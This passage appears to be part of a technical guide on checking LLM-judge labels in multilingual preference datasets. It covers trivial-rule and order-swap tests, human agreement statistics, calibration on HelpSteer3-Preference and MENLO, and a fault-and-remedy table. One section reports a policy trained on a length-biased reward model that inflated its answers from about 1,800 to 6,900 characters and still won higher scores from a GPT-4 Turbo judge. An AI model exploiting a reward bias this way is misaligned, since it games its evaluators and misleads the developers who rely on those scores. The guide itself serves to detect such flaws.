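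A usable pair has two different, complete responses and a label that prefers one of them. Usable pairs have to be counted after the last filter, because a filter can remove whole languages, as Devine's did. Prompts have to be counted separately, because four ranked responses to one prompt can produce six pairs, so 600 pairs may come from only 100 prompts.

A language-identification program can check whether each response is in the language the user would expect. This is usually the language of the prompt, but not if the user asks for a translation. A chosen response in the wrong language is nearly always a labelling error. Rejecting a response for being in the wrong language is valid, but if too many pairs do this, the model can learn little else from them. If the rejected response is in English in 60 of 90 Turkish pairs, only 30 pairs show what makes one Turkish answer better than another.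 These programs are unreliable on very short answers and mixed-language text, so a speaker of the language should read some of the responses that passed as well as some that failed.

### Testing trivial rules

A trivial rule picks a response without considering whether it answers the question. It might always pick the longer response, the one from a particular generator, the translated one, or the English one when the other is in another language. For each language, the developer applies each rule to every pair and counts how often it picks the response labeled as preferred. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, always picking the directly written response over the translated one would have reproduced most of the labels.

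A rule that predicts the labels well isn't proof of a fault, because longer answers are sometimes better. Human labels on the same pairs show how much of the pattern to expect. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, made this comparison with an open-source toolkit. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each pair. Their measure combines how often a rule matches the labels with how often it applies:

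$$\text{strength} = \frac{a - 0.5}{0.5} \times c$$

Here $c$ is the share of pairs in which the rule picks a response, and $a$ is the share of those in which it picks the chosen response. The first factor is kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50 percent, which is correct when the order of the responses is random. If a rule picks a response in 90 percent of pairs and picks the chosen response in 70 percent of those, its strength is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

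| Rule: choose the response that | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo's labels followed all three rules more closely than the experts' labels did. For verbosity, the experts' labels were already at about 0.31, and GPT-4 Turbo's were only about 0.07 higher, compared with 0.06 higher for the non-experts'. Findeis and colleagues used another model to decide which response was more verbose or formal, but a developer who wants to check length can count characters instead.

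Even a modest pattern in the labels can become a strong bias after training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models, one trained on the English parts of its human-labelled dataset and the other on the multilingual part. Preferred responses were on average 9 to 19 percent longer than the others in the English parts and 3.6 percent longer in the multilingual part. On test pairs where both responses were short, each model picked the better one about 85 percent of the time. When the better response was short and the worse one was long, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent for the English model and 78.3 percent for the multilingual one.

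The team also trained a policy with each reward model. On MT-Bench, the average response grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920 with the English reward model but barely changed with the multilingual one, at 1,830. GPT-4 Turbo scored the policy with longer responses higher, 9.24 against 8.81, so an evaluation with that judge alone would have missed the problem. The two parts of the dataset also differ in their prompts and annotators, so length bias in the labels may not be the only cause.

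### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, the judge labels a sample of pairs twice more, once in the original order and once with the responses swapped. If repeating the original order changes 5 percent of the labels and swapping changes 20 percent, position causes most of the instability. Each language needs its own sample, since position bias can differ between languages. If the judge ranked a whole list, the list should be reshuffled at random instead of swapped. The test is unnecessary for a reward model that scores one response at a time.

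Someone who received the dataset from elsewhere needs the judge's exact version and instructions to repeat the labelling. If the documentation omits them, that is itself a reason for caution.

### How many pairs native speakers should label

The speakers see each prompt with its two responses in random order, without the model's label or the generators' names. The sample should be drawn at random from the pairs that remain after filtering, because the policy will learn from those pairs. At least three people should label each pair, for reasons explained below.

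If the model's labels match a speaker's on a share $p$ of $n$ pairs, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and 75 percent agreement, this is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06. The true agreement is therefore probably between 69 and 81 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs:

| Pairs labelled | Margin at 75 percent agreement |
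|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 800 | ±3 points |

With two equally likely labels, chance alone would give 50 percent agreement. Agreement of 75 percent is then a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the margin of 6 percentage points becomes 0.12 on the kappa scale.

Each language needs its own sample. Two hundred pairs spread over ten languages give only 20 per language, so a good overall figure could hide a language in which the judge does no better than chance. At the prices Lambert gives, three labels on each of 200 pairs would cost from about $600 to $6,000 or more per language. In a dataset as small as Mitsu, where no language has more than 97 prompts, the speakers can label every pair.

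The treatment of ties can greatly change the measured agreement between a judge and human speakers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports a check of an LLM judge by one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 samples per language. The judge and the speakers agreed in 77 percent of 292 cases, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.66 in every language. Only 20 of the 67 disagreements reversed the preferred response. In the other 47, one side called a tie. When both picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 percent of the time, and this figure is more relevant to a dataset that discards ties. Because each language had only one speaker, the check can't show how often two speakers would have agreed.

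### Why the comparison is with other people

Agreement of 75 percent between a judge model and human speakers is poor only if speakers agree with each other more often. Suppose each speaker of a language has an 85 percent chance of picking the response that most speakers prefer, independently of the others. Two speakers then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, of pairs, so a judge that agrees with individual speakers 75 percent of the time is about as reliable as one of them. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with any one speaker only 85 percent of the time.

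A person may judge the same pair of responses differently the second time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to or from a tie.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between model and human labels into a yes-or-no test. It requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and measures whether the model's labels or that person's agree better with the labels from the rest of the group. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a human annotator, and it passes if, with that allowance, it matches or beats at least half of the people.

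This works best when the same people label every example, which is rare in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test draws three human labels for each item, measures agreement, replaces one label with the model's and measures again. The model passes if the following holds in at least 95 percent of repetitions on resampled items:

$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

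$R_h$ is the agreement among the three people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the judge replaces one of them, both corrected for chance much as kappa is. The judge may therefore increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, suppose three Swahili speakers agree with one another on 78 percent of pairs (a kappa of 0.56), and the judge agrees with each of them on 75 percent (0.50). The mixed group has one pairing of two people and two pairings of a person with the judge, so its average kappa is 0.52. The fall of 0.04 is just within the allowance of 0.044. With 200 items, sampling error would almost certainly make this judge fail, even though its raw agreement is only 3 points lower than the speakers'.

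Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. On MultiPref, human agreement was only 0.28. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while adding Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, far outside the allowance. About 100 items were often enough, but tasks with only two labels needed more, which is a reason to sample 200 preference pairs.

The recommended minimum human agreement for using the test is 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1. Speakers who agree that little have no clear common preference for a model to match. The test also can't detect a bias that people and the model share, such as a preference for long answers, because the shared bias makes them agree.

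### How often researchers check their judges

Researchers often skip the human check in the languages that need it most. For the 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 49 also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages, and 33 of those fell within the survey's scope. A count from the survey's own tables shows how these 33 papers checked their judges:

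| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or known answers, in every language judged | 15 |
| Against people or known answers, in some of the languages | 3 |
| Against people or known answers, in English only | 2 |
| Against people or known answers, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| None | 8 |

In the survey, 23 papers, or 70 percent, validated the judge in at least one language. Fewer than half did so in every language they used it for, and some of those reported one figure for all languages combined. Three of the eight papers with no validation used the judge on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family, and ten of those used only GPT models, so a bias in that family could affect all of their results.

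These counts cover judges that evaluate outputs. The survey excludes papers in which models label data for training or analysis, so it doesn't show how often the makers of preference datasets check their labels. Some work uses models in both ways. Mitsu is among the 33 because GPT-4 also scored the models trained on it. Its entry records a consistency check but no comparison with people.

The survey's checklist covers both uses, so a dataset's makers can apply it too. Its main questions for them are:

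- Which languages did the judge handle, and how much data does each have?
- In which of these did someone validate the judge, and in which did nobody?
- What is the statistical uncertainty in each language?
- Did people evaluate at least a sample in each language?
- How did the researchers choose these people, and what were their language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest?
- Does the analysis allow for disagreement and bias among the people?
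- Did the researchers try several judges, or a simpler measure that needs no judge?

The checklist sets no sample size and doesn't include trivial-rule or order-swapping tests, so it complements the six checks but can't replace them.

### Using HelpSteer3-Preference to calibrate a judge

A developer can test a judge on existing human labels before paying for new ones. One such dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs and a licence that allows commercial use. Most pairs are in English, and 8,063 are in 13 other languages, ranging from about 2,400 in Chinese to about 170 in Indonesian. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian each have fewer than 200, even before removing ties.

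Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. The translation company Translated recruited annotators fluent in each language. Three to five of them labelled each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

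The team then kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded pairs where even those three differed widely, and rounded the average. If five annotators gave −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the three kept are 1, 1 and 2, and the final label is 1, which doesn't reflect the first annotator's strong objection to the second response. The reported kappa of 0.857 for the multilingual pairs was calculated after this filtering and counts near misses as partial agreement, so it overstates how often two annotators would agree on an ordinary pair. A developer shouldn't use it as the human benchmark for a judge.

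To calibrate a judge, the developer has it label the pairs in one language and compares its choices with the human ones. The same pairs show how well a rule such as "choose the longer response" predicts human labels in that language. If the developer rewrites the judge's instructions to improve agreement, they should measure the final agreement on a separate set of pairs. The judge must not have already learned from the dataset used to calibrate it. HelpSteer3-Preference is unsuitable for calibrating mR3, for example, because Anugraha and colleagues trained mR3 on it and used its validation pairs to choose the order of the training data.

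The annotation guidelines limit what the labels can calibrate:

- **Fluency:** Annotators were to ignore small grammatical errors unless the two responses were otherwise equal.
- **Language choice:** The guidelines assume that the user reads English. An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses two points for clarity on a five-point scale, while a Japanese answer loses four.
- **Length:** Annotators who found two responses equally good were to prefer the shorter one slightly.
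- **Harm and advice:** The team removed unsafe prompts and requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

The dataset is therefore most useful for general helpfulness and accuracy in widely spoken languages. MENLO is a better source for fluency and local tone. Whitehouse and colleagues recruited native speakers from the region of each of its 47 language varieties, and at least three of them rated each pair. MENLO has about 137 pairs per variety, about 39 of them on fluency, so a fluency result for one variety has a margin of error of about 14 points.

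MENLO also shows why a calibration test has to use the same format as the labelling. GPT-4.1's scores matched the human ratings on win, loss or tie 41.7 percent of the time when it scored each response alone, and 59.2 percent when it scored both together.

### Training a trial model

The final check is to train two copies of a small model, one on the dataset and one on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses assigned at random. If both copies improve equally, the labels contributed nothing. This comparison matters most for ORPO, which also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, because imitating good text can improve the model even if the labels are worthless.

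The evaluation needs new prompts in each language and a judge model from a different family than the labelling model and the generators. Native speakers should compare some of the same responses, because a judge model can exaggerate the improvement, as it did in Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment. Response length, the language of the answers and scores on a knowledge or reading test are also useful to track, since with Mitsu's full dataset, chat scores rose but reading scores fell.

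If the judge's scores show a clear gain in a language but speakers of that language don't find one, the developer should reject the labels for that language. If the speakers also find a gain, the result is less conclusive, because training a larger model on the same data may have a different effect.

### Faults, signs and remedies

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs in a language | Low count after the last filter | Add prompts, filter within each language, or stop claiming to cover it |
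| Chosen response in the wrong language | Language check flags it | Correct or drop the label |
| Labels that teach only language choice | Most rejected responses are in the wrong language | Add pairs with both responses in the right language |
| Length bias | "Choose the longer" fits the model's labels better than human ones | Pair responses of similar length, or set a length penalty for each language |
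| Generator shortcut | One generator supplies nearly all chosen or rejected responses | Take both responses from the same generator, or balance the generators |
| Judge favours its own model family | It picks that family's responses more often than people do | Use a judge from another family |
| Preference for English | English responses win more often than speakers choose them | Settle wrong-language responses by rule before judging |
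| Preference for machine translation | Translated responses win more often than speakers choose them | Compare translations only with translations |
| Position bias | Swapping changes many more labels than repeating | Judge both orders, then combine the verdicts or drop the pair |
| Unstable labels | Repeating the same order changes many labels | Rank several times and drop the pairs that keep changing |
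| Uneven score cut-off | The filter keeps very different shares of each language | Set a separate cut-off for each language |
| Judge can't assess the language | Speakers agree with one another but not with the judge | Change the judge or pay for human labels |
| No common preference | Speakers rarely agree with one another | Clarify the instructions, or record separate labels for each community |
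| Improvement visible only to a judge | The LLM judge reports a gain that people don't see | Reject the labels for that language and relabel with another judge |
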